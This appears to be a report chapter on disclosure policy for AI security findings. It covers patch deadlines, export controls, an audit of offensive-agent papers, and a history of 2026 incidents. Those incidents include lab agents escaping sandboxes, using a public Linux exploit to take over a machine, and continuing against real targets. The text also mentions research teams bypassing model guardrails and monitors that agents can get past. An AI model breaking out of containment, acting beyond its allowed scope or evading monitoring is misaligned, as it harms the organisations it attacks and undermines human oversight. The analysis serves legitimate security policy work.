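Someone who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards also knows whom to tell, the model's provider, but the fix is rarely as complete. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 stops nearly all uses of the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, but a different technique may still work. The same weakness can affect several companies' models, and nobody can patch every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

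In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form used by MITRE, a security organisation, has 53. The organisations that receive reports don't pass them on by default, so a researcher who finds such a weakness in five companies' models may have to file five different reports. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers and coordinators.

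An agent failure mode is a recurring way in which an agent or its safeguards go wrong. Often no single organization is responsible for it. The causes of the Hugging Face incident included the model's training, the benchmark's unsolved tasks and the shared package service. Another laboratory's agents might break out of a different sandbox for similar reasons. Each tester can reduce the risk with tighter network rules or a gate on actions, but no update will remove it everywhere.

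One incident can involve both software flaws and agent behaviour worth reporting. OpenAI's agents got out through ordinary software flaws, previously unknown, in the package service. Reporting those flaws to the software's maker would not settle how much to publish about the agents' behaviour.

### From full disclosure to shorter deadlines

Security researchers have argued about publication since the 1990s. As Happe and colleagues describe it, supporters of full disclosure published flaws and tools to force vendors to act and to warn defenders. Vendors and emergency response teams preferred private reports that left time to write a patch before publication. Giving vendors a deadline became a common compromise.

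From 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, with up to 30 more days for users to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* in November that the team had dropped the extra 30 days. With a few exceptions, it will now publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

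The team gives three reasons, all due to language models. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. And the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one.

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that companies would fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

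Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change. From January 2027, the company will cut its disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. It will still agree on longer periods for some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure or technical standards. Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the old deadline and still unpublished, so a deadline may be less strict in practice.

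Shorter deadlines help only if somebody can write and install patches that quickly. The policy expert Melissa Hathaway argues that this job is now too large for vendors and researchers working separately. She calls for a coordinated national and international effort that includes governments and infrastructure operators, according to the abstract of her article that Schneier (2026) posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

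### The Wassenaar dispute

Governments have also tried to control who receives offensive tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which military and dual-use goods need an export licence. After the Arab Spring, activists showed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In response, Britain and France got "intrusion software" added to the list in 2013 (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

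The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted data or changed how a program ran. The controls applied to systems for operating such software and technology for developing it. But defenders use the same techniques. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) found the definition broad enough to include vulnerability scanners and ordinary debugging tools.

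The US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many warned that the rule could cripple legitimate research, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Hinck writes that the rule could have required a licence to send an exploit abroad, or even to show one to a foreign national. The US withdrew the proposal and went back to the other members, who in 2017 narrowed the controls to software for "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to incidents. The final American rule took effect in May 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

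The revised rule relies much more on who receives a tool and why. It allows exports to most destinations without a licence, unless the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. This is sensible, but the rule is little help in deciding what to publish because it does not cover software that anyone can freely obtain. A researcher who posts a tool publicly may therefore face less paperwork than one who shares it with a few foreign colleagues.

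### Why software norms may not carry over

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages because it feared misuse. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Researchers who released similar models also borrowed from that field, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work for software in particular because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it easily.

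Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing was normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

For each publication, Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask whether attackers or defenders would get the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could use it, whether there is an effective fix, and how hard the fix would be to spread. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves.

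They tentatively conclude that publishing is less good for security in AI than in software, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies only partly to offensive cyber agents, which mostly attack software. But the conclusion may still hold for agent failure modes, because a tendency that comes from a model's training has no faulty line of code to correct.

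Agents have probably also moved the Goldilocks zone. They make publishing more dangerous because more people can use a research paper, including those who couldn't have turned it into a working attack themselves but can now ask an agent to try. They also make publishing matter less, because more attackers have agents that could make the discovery without the paper. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

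Someone who writes an exploit for one product can warn its maker and wait for a patch before publishing. Happe and colleagues argue that the developer of a general-purpose agent can't do this, because the agent has no particular target. The developer would have to warn the owner of everything the agent might attack.

The agent also becomes more capable with each new model it runs on, as cochise did. Researchers often justify releasing an agent by saying that it is too weak to misuse. That may be true at publication but no longer hold a year later, and they can't recall the copies by then. They should judge a release by the models people are likely to run the agent with over the next few years.

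### The case for withholding

The argument for keeping a finding secret has three premises:

1. The finding gives attackers something they lack.
2. They will use it before defenders can respond.
3. The harm this causes exceeds the benefit of publication.

Attackers may already have the finding, or may soon discover it themselves. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who found a serious flaw in Linux and agreed with its distributors to keep it secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Anthropic also reports that different parties are finding the same flaws more often, but gives no figures.

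Shevlane and Dafoe would answer that we should consider all attackers, not only the best. A state's hackers may know about a failure that thousands of less capable criminals don't. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every research group could say that. A researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good argument against publishing a detailed recipe, but a much weaker one against publishing a general observation that many people have already made.

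The second premise has a different problem. It may rule out publishing at all, because defenders may never finish responding to an agent failure mode. Defenders also can't respond to a failure they haven't heard of, but a tester could give laboratories and harness makers the details first, with a fixed date for publication, as Project Zero does with vendors. By that date, the laboratories and harness makers will have made most of the easy changes, and waiting longer would probably achieve little.

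The third premise depends on a judgement that people tend to make badly, because the damage done by criminals who copy a published method is easier to see than the break-ins prevented by engineers who read about it. A laboratory that finds an embarrassing failure in its own product also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing it.

The best reply is that publication can't be undone, whereas a tester who waits can still publish later. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every release decision as irreversible and judges material by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. The benchmark tests whether people can trick models into helping with things like indiscriminate weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. The rule fits less well for a finding that agents sometimes act out of scope. Irreversibility is a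 good reason to delay publishing a finding, but not to withhold it permanently, because defenders stay exposed in the meantime.

### The case for publishing

The argument for publishing also has three premises:

1. Defenders, buyers and regulators need to know how agents fail.
2. Secrecy leaves the field to those who already know.
3. People can't trust claims that they can't check.

Critics of the first premise can say that these groups need the conclusion and not the method. That is true of a hospital choosing between two agents, which only needs a score showing which one stays in scope more often. But engineers who have to fix the problem need to know its cause. From the miss rates that Yang and colleagues measured, engineers could have learned only that their gates were bad. The explanation that the requests left out the scope was more useful, because anyone could then add the missing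 sentence. So defenders need some of the method, though they can usually do without working attack code.

The second premise assumes that the people who already know about a failure are dangerous enough to justify telling everyone else. If only two groups of attackers know about it, publishing might raise that number to two hundred. However, secrecy also keeps defenders from learning from each other. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It needed that warning far more than it needed instructions for breaking in, so the example supports publishing warnings but does little to support publishing exploits.

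A tester can let a few trusted auditors check the evidence without showing it to anyone else, as Maple and colleagues do. Public release also doesn't guarantee that anyone can check a claim. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. An auditor with the full records may therefore learn more than a member of the public with only the code.

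The weak point is who chooses the auditors. So far, the outside review that Maple and colleagues mention has come from a member of MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark. The public would have much better reason to trust the result if the tester didn't pick the auditor and the auditor could publish a disagreement.

### Between silence and full release

Testers can publish their findings and redact the parts that an attacker could use directly. Maple and colleagues publish each system's overall grade, the scoring rules and the error rates of their automated judges, but withhold the exact prompts, the code and the specific attacks. They also withhold each system's scores for particular hazards, partly because they can't yet give a proper margin of error. Withholding those scores protects companies from unfair comparisons, and keeping the prompts private limits contamination.

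Redacting a step from a paper offers less protection than it used to, because an attacker's model that can work out a flaw from its patch may also be able to reconstruct the missing step from the rest of the paper. Before publishing, a researcher could run a contained test of whether a strong model can fill in the gap from the redacted version.

Delaying publication works best when it gives someone time to make a particular repair, such as a patch for a program flaw. For an agent failure mode, the tester could tell the makers of the main harnesses, give them 60 days to add a check, and publish when the 60 days are up. A delay with no end date tends to become permanent, since there is always another system that somebody hasn't fixed.

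Researchers share gated code only with people whose identity and purpose they have checked. This lets other experts repeat the experiment, but a leak becomes more likely as more people receive the code. If 50 groups have the code and each has a 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 64%, assuming the leaks are independent. With 10 groups, it is about 18%.

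Tiered release combines these methods. The public gets the warning, defenders with a good reason get the test, and a handful of auditors get everything. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that each part of a publication helps different people. A skilled attacker may need only the central idea, while a less skilled one needs the code or an easy tool. Publishing a finding without code can still lead others to write the code, so a tier describes who can use the finding now and may be out of date within months.

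Releasing code may also change a European researcher's legal position. Happe and colleagues read Article 2(6) of the EU's AI Act as exempting AI systems built and put into service only for scientific research, and Article 2(8) as exempting research and testing before a product reaches the market, but they find the scope of these exemptions unclear. Publishing an agent under an open-source licence might count as putting it into service, and the Act could then apply if the agent were classed as high-risk. A paper that describes a failure without releasing a working system would probably raise fewer legal questions.

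### Training attackers and releasing defenders

A more ambitious proposal is to build an AI attacker, keep it contained and publish only the lessons learned from it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues proposed this in February 2026 in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that agents don't need to be expert hackers to be dangerous, because failed attempts cost little. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 1,000 succeeds, each success costs $2,000 on average, and the attacker profits from any victim who yields more than that. Since criminals can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, defenders need to find out what such agents can do before criminals do.

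Their plan works like this:

1. Researchers train offensive agents in isolated cyber ranges that copy real systems and record every action.
2. They test each version and assign it to a release tier, which determines where it may run.
3. The agents find flaws in the range, and the researchers turn the records into patches, tests and training material.
4. They use this material to build agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and release those to the public.

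Zhuo and colleagues discuss several objections themselves: good attack data is scarce, today's agents use specialist security tools poorly, attackers might find agents too unreliable to adopt, and progress in AI might stall. The summer's break-ins and the Zero Energy results have since answered most of these objections. It is still unclear how to ensure that only responsible researchers use an expert hacking agent once one exists, which is their most serious worry. They suggest access controls because they doubt that a model's safety training would be enough.

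The plan also depends on containment, which failed several times in the summer. An agent trained specifically to attack would be harder to contain, and rewarding it for every successful break-in on the range could teach it to get around obstacles, as OpenAI's training sometimes taught its research model to do.

A harder problem is whether anyone can build a purely defensive agent. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people can sometimes use defensive knowledge to improve an attack. Their example is Grover, a model that wrote fake news and could also detect it. When its makers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Similarly, an attacker could run a defensive agent on stolen code to get a list of flaws, or practise against its detector until the attack goes unnoticed. The agent's patches could also reveal the flaws they fix.

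The proposal still has some value, because a repair agent saves an attacker less work than a complete hacking agent would, and it saves defenders a great deal. But the released agent needs its own test, in which people try to use it for attacks, because calling it defensive doesn't show whether it can be misused.

### Weighing one finding

The decision comes down to a comparison. Publishing improves security if

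**expected harm averted > expected harm enabled**

The left side is the number of incidents expected without publication, times the share that publication would prevent, times the average loss. The right side is the number of attackers who gain something they lacked, times the extra successful attacks each carries out, times the average loss. If the average loss is the same on both sides, it cancels, so we can't decide whether to publish a finding from its severity alone. Silvanovich similarly says that the severity of a program flaw affects the damage but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw.

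Suppose a tester discovers that agents lose track of their scope late in long jobs, because the harness shortens its record of the job and drops the client's limits. This mostly causes accidents, but a hostile website could also try to trigger it. Suppose the flaw would cause 100 incidents over the next year if nobody published it, and each attacker who learned of it would carry out 0.1 successful attacks on average. All the numbers here are invented.

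| Level of detail | Incidents averted | Attackers who gain | Incidents enabled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning, with advice to restate the limits regularly | 20 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| The same, plus the conditions, failure rates and a harmless test for engineers | 60 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| The same, plus working code that triggers the failure in named products | 65 | 400 | 40 | 25 |

Each added level of detail has to avert more incidents than it enables, and so does the package as a whole. Full release passes this test when compared with publishing nothing, since it averts 65 incidents and enables 40. But the working code fails it, because adding the code to the middle level averts only 5 more incidents and enables 35 more. The tester should therefore publish the middle level and give the code privately to the makers of the named products.

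The answer also changes with the inputs. If each attacker carried out two successful attacks instead of 0.1, the middle level would enable 100 incidents and avert 60, and even the warning would avert only as many incidents as it enabled. That rate is plausible, because one person with an agent can try thousands of targets. At that rate, the tester would do better to warn the harness makers privately and wait. But if attackers were about to discover the failure anyway, publishing would enable only the attacks it brought forward, and the right side would shrink.

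Nobody has measured most of these inputs for agent failures. We don't know how many organisations change anything after reading a warning, how many attackers read this kind of research and couldn't have managed without it, or how many more attacks they then carry out. We also don't know how often people discover the same failure mode independently. The closest measurements are for software flaws, such as the cost of turning a Firefox fix into an exploit. The comparison also leaves out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account, which could justify publishing when the security benefits and harms are close.

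Happe and colleagues want conferences and journals to require a structured assessment of dual use with each paper, covering who benefits, what safeguards exist, how easily others could deploy the work and whether the authors could reverse the release. The first assessments would mostly be guesses, but if authors recorded them as numbers, other researchers could compare them a year later with what attackers and defenders did.

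## What testers publish in practice

Few academic papers on offensive agents contain the kind of assessment that Happe and colleagues want. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced such an agent. Researchers acknowledged dual use in 57% of the papers but reported a concrete step against misuse in only 15%.

### The audit of 54 papers

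In June 2026, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. Scopus misses many preprints, so they also screened 186 later papers that cite either of two early studies in the field, and kept 19. To be included, a paper had to present an agent that carries out attacks and report results from running it.

They coded every paper on eleven points taken from the ethics rules of security conferences and from the Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 ethical principles for computing research.

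| What Happe and Cito looked for | What they found in the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| An ethics statement | 37 papers, 20 of them with a separate section |
| Who benefits | All name someone, 30 name two or more groups |
| Good and bad consequences | 24 discuss both, 4 of them weigh one against the other |
| Dual use | 31 acknowledge it |
| The effect of better models | 9 mention it, 2 of them as a danger |
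| Protection of the laboratory and test targets | 49 describe it |
| Review by an ethics board | 1 mentions a review, 9 others may have needed one |
| New software flaws | 1 paper found some and reported them to the vendors |
| Bypassed model guardrails | 9 papers, none of which mentions telling the provider |
| Release | 21 released code and 6 more printed attack prompts, 4 withheld or gated code for security reasons, 23 don't say |
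| Advice for defenders | 17 give some, 4 of them specific to AI attackers |

Eight papers make up the 15%. In four of them, the researchers withheld their code or restricted access to it. The other four include advice for defenders specific to AI attackers, such as setting traps that waste an agent's time.

The size of the gap depends on this strict definition. If general advice such as hardening systems also counts, the share rises to a third. Such advice probably deserves some credit, because nearly all of these agents use well-known attacks, which ordinary hardening can stop. Happe and Cito also calculate a very generous figure of 70%, which assumes that every team that said nothing about its code kept it back for safety. That is unlikely to be true of all 23 papers, since researchers have many other reasons not to release code.

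Laboratory protections, which 91% of papers describe, don't restrict how other people use a published agent. A sandbox keeps the agent from damaging the researchers' own network, but anyone who downloads the agent can run it without the sandbox.

Researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged dual use in 19 of 27 papers, compared with 12 of 27 for those who didn't. They also gave defenders advice more often. Perhaps people who release an attack tool feel they have to justify it. With so few papers, though, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Unreleased code is still not a reliable sign of care.

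The silence about reporting bypassed guardrails is easier to interpret. In nine papers, the researchers got past a model's refusals, and in three more they chose a model because it refused less. Three other teams contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, so contact was possible. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see a bypass as a by-product of the work rather than a finding. They include themselves, since the practice goes back to both of the early studies they started from, one of which is their own.

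Researchers usually justified building an agent by citing the shortage of penetration testers or the wish to make security testing more widely available. They gave these reasons in 39 papers and cited preparing defenders in only 8.

The audit measures only what papers report. A team could have told a provider about a bypass privately and left it out of the paper. Happe did the first round of coding alone and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement. This process would catch coding mistakes, but probably not a poorly defined category. The audit also excludes benchmarks and capability evaluations, so it doesn't cover the kind of test that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

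### What conferences now require

Most of the 54 papers predate the main security conferences' 2026 ethics rules. All six conferences that Happe and Cito examined can now reject a paper that doesn't meet their rules, but the rules differ a lot.

Of six security conferences, USENIX Security has the most extensive ethics requirements. Authors must include a titled ethics section, identify who the work affects, weigh the harms and benefits, and explain their decision to go ahead. They must also describe their mitigations or list the risks they have not mitigated. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires the titled section, but makes most of the other requirements conditional. ACM CCS follows the USENIX requirements when a paper raises ethical issues, and NDSS expects authors to anticipate harm from publishing as well as from the research itself. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors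 only a sentence or two of guidance. None of the six requires a discussion of dual use in every paper.

Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will lead to much mitigation. Suppose a team builds an agent that uses known flaws to break into an isolated laboratory network. An ethics board usually has nothing to review because the experiment involves no human participants, and the team has no new flaws to disclose. The team can write a page about stakeholders and possible harm, then post the code for anyone to use.

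Their doubt seems justified, because only 7 of the 31 papers that acknowledge dual use report a concrete countermeasure. But USENIX's requirement to list unmitigated risks may do some good, since it gives reviewers something specific to object to. Repeating the audit on papers written under the new rules would help settle the question.

Happe and Cito offer their own checklist for papers on offensive agents. In brief, researchers should:

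- include an ethics section that identifies the people affected, weighs the harms and benefits, and explains why they published
- describe concrete ways to misuse the agent, how better models could change the risk, and which harms remain
- involve an ethics board if the work affects people or outside systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet
- report new flaws to vendors and guardrail bypasses to model providers
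- tell defenders how to protect themselves against the agent

The point about the public internet goes beyond what the conferences ask for. It would have applied to AISI's July tests, in which the agents had open internet access.

### How fast the summer's incidents became public

Laboratories and institutes face a different problem when a test goes wrong, because outsiders may still be in danger during the investigation. The table shows when each organisation recognised what had happened and when it told the public.

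| Organisation | Recognised the problem | First public account | Fuller accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 13–16 July | 16 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July | 28 July, 26 August |
| Anthropic | Late July, with a fourth case in August | 30 July | 9 September |
| AISI | 28 July | 4 August | 23 October |

These first accounts came out quickly. Hugging Face published within days of the attack. It did not yet know who was responsible or whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it said so. It had already fixed the flaws that let the intruder in, so it could outline them without helping anyone repeat the attack. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which was useful only if they heard promptly.

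OpenAI did not publicly name the package service through which its agents had escaped until 28 July, after the maker, JFrog, had fixed the flaw they used. Other companies use the same software, Artifactory, so attackers would have known where to look if OpenAI had named it earlier. Hugging Face's long report of 27 July also mentioned only an unspecified package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had privately told JFrog about a different flaw in Artifactory on 6 July, two days before the escape. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, noted that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with eight separate flaws.

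Some of the other omissions had less to do with unfixed flaws. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with the short update OpenAI issued alongside it. At that point OpenAI still hadn't said when it realised its models were responsible. Its August account came about five weeks after the first disclosure. The technical report describes the warning signs in May and June, including agents' use of exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face in late May, but still refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1".

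Leaving an affected company unnamed is reasonable if that company prefers it. Withholding the warning signs is harder to judge. An investigation takes time, and publishing half-understood facts can mislead people. But the news that OpenAI's staff had let a run continue would not have helped anyone break into a system, and other laboratories could have used it to check their own alerts.

Early accounts also needed correcting. Hugging Face changed its long report to make clear that the agent had used an unsecured program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and that Modal itself had not been hacked. The first disclosure had not named the models whose guardrails hindered the responders, but the long report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

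Anthropic's first count of break-ins was too low. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it used an AI agent to search its records, and the search missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting records for METR. The runs contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

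Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Publishing three cases in July and correcting the number in September was probably better than waiting for a complete search, because the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

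Anthropic did less well at explaining what the incidents meant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers criticism of a letter telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better.

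AISI took a week to publish. It told OpenAI on 3 August that one of the company's models was involved, a day before both organisations published. AISI also released its prompts, which let outsiders judge how clear the rules had been. In October it published a further investigation on the same day that Anthropic published its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Publishing on the same day is a good arrangement because readers can compare the developer's explanation with an outsider's, and the developer doesn't get to publish first.

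### Flaws that models find

JFrog had a handful of flaws to fix, and a large customer helped it reproduce them and check the patches. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, and Anthropic's announcement in April gave the rough total and a few examples.

No one can patch a flaw using only a total, and outsiders can't check how serious the flaws are until the details are published. The total did give software makers notice that a great many reports were coming. The details become public under Anthropic's disclosure policy, which has a 90-day limit. In January, that limit drops to 30 days for most serious flaws.

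These deadlines assume that someone can write the patches in time. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a popular program receives 40 serious reports on the same day and can fix two a week. After 30 days, about 31 of the flaws would still have no patch, and a tester who strictly enforced a 30-day deadline would publish them while every user was still exposed. After 90 days, about 14 would still have no patch. Letting the deadline slip, as Anthropic has done for some serious flaws, protects users in the short run, but a vendor who expects this has less reason to hurry. Attaching a tested patch to each report would probably help overstretched maintainers more than any change to the deadline.

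### When a reviewer has seen more than the public

Decisions to withhold evidence are hardest to judge when the evidence would change a reader's mind. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of the August risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their makers didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the company's internal version of the report.

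The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. If they show how an agent can get past a monitor, publishing them could help someone do it again. But removing them also changed the conclusion a careful reader would reach, and a company shouldn't benefit from that, even by accident. When withheld evidence weakens the public argument, the company could at least say so and indicate how much it matters. In this case METR disclosed the problem instead, so readers know that the monitoring is weaker than it looks, but not how much weaker.

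Anthropic could have stopped METR from saying this, because the terms of that review let the company veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, but a veto makes favourable reviews less convincing even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, five of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, only two of them critical, and has no way of knowing about the other three.

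METR's arrangements with companies changed several times during 2026:

- For a review in March of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) saw a version with five passages that the company had redacted from the public one.
- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.
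- In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Testers withhold exploits for the first reason. The second protects the company rather than the public, although details that would speed up a rival's research could also matter for safety.

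The new terms had a serious test in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

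METR published its October review in full, although the agreement allowed a veto. It later had to leave out most of its best evidence under an agreement without one, probably because it had seen far more the second time. Greater access gives an evaluator a better basis for its conclusions, but more of that basis may be unpublishable, and outsiders can't repeat a test whose evidence is missing. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

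METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece, also describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Any such agreement should include at least this right to disclose. Without it, readers can't tell whether a conclusion has strong private evidence behind it or none.

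A redaction made for commercial reasons may also last much longer than a delay to allow repairs. OpenAI stayed silent about Artifactory only until there was a patch, but patching a vulnerability doesn't make a company's training methods safe to share with competitors.

### Who uses what testers publish

The case for or against publishing depends on whether attackers and defenders act on what they read, and there is little evidence that they do. Happe and Cito note that anyone can obtain at least 21 of the agents in their audit, but they report no case of an attacker using one, and nobody seems to have counted such cases.

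The NCSC reported that some of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen since September used agent software written for red teaming. This is the best evidence about attackers, and it suggests that criminals adopt tools made for authorised testing. However, the press account omits how many attacks there were, which tools the attackers used, and whether they could have carried out the attacks without them.

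Identifying a tool from its traces is also difficult. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that the intruder's software appeared to be built on a harness for security research. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's agents, running in a security test, but a reader of that disclosure could easily have concluded that criminals had misused a published tool.

Those agents provide the clearest case of a published exploit enabling an attack. On 19 July, some of them noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published Linux flaw. They retrieved the public exploit, adapted it to the machine and used it to gain full control, according to OpenAI's technical report. This shows that an agent can use a published exploit without a skilled person to interpret it. But the agents also found several unknown flaws by themselves that month, so they might well have succeeded without the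 exploit. OpenAI also predicts that attackers will deliberately build such groups of cooperating agents, which is plausible but isn't evidence that anyone has copied the incident.

The link between publication and action is easier to trace for defenders. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models. JFrog's customers received patches for flaws OpenAI had reported. Hugging Face's responders used a published open-weight model to analyse the attack, although it is a general-purpose model rather than a security researcher's tool.

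These cases don't show that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders have good reasons to describe what they learned and from whom, while attackers keep quiet about their methods. The defenders' examples also mostly involve warnings and patches, not complete agents. Agencies that investigate attacks could improve the evidence considerably by recording which published tools they find and how much the attackers had altered them. Researchers could help by giving each released agent a recognisable signature. Competent attackers would remove it, but less skilled ones, who gain the most from a ready-made tool, often wouldn't.
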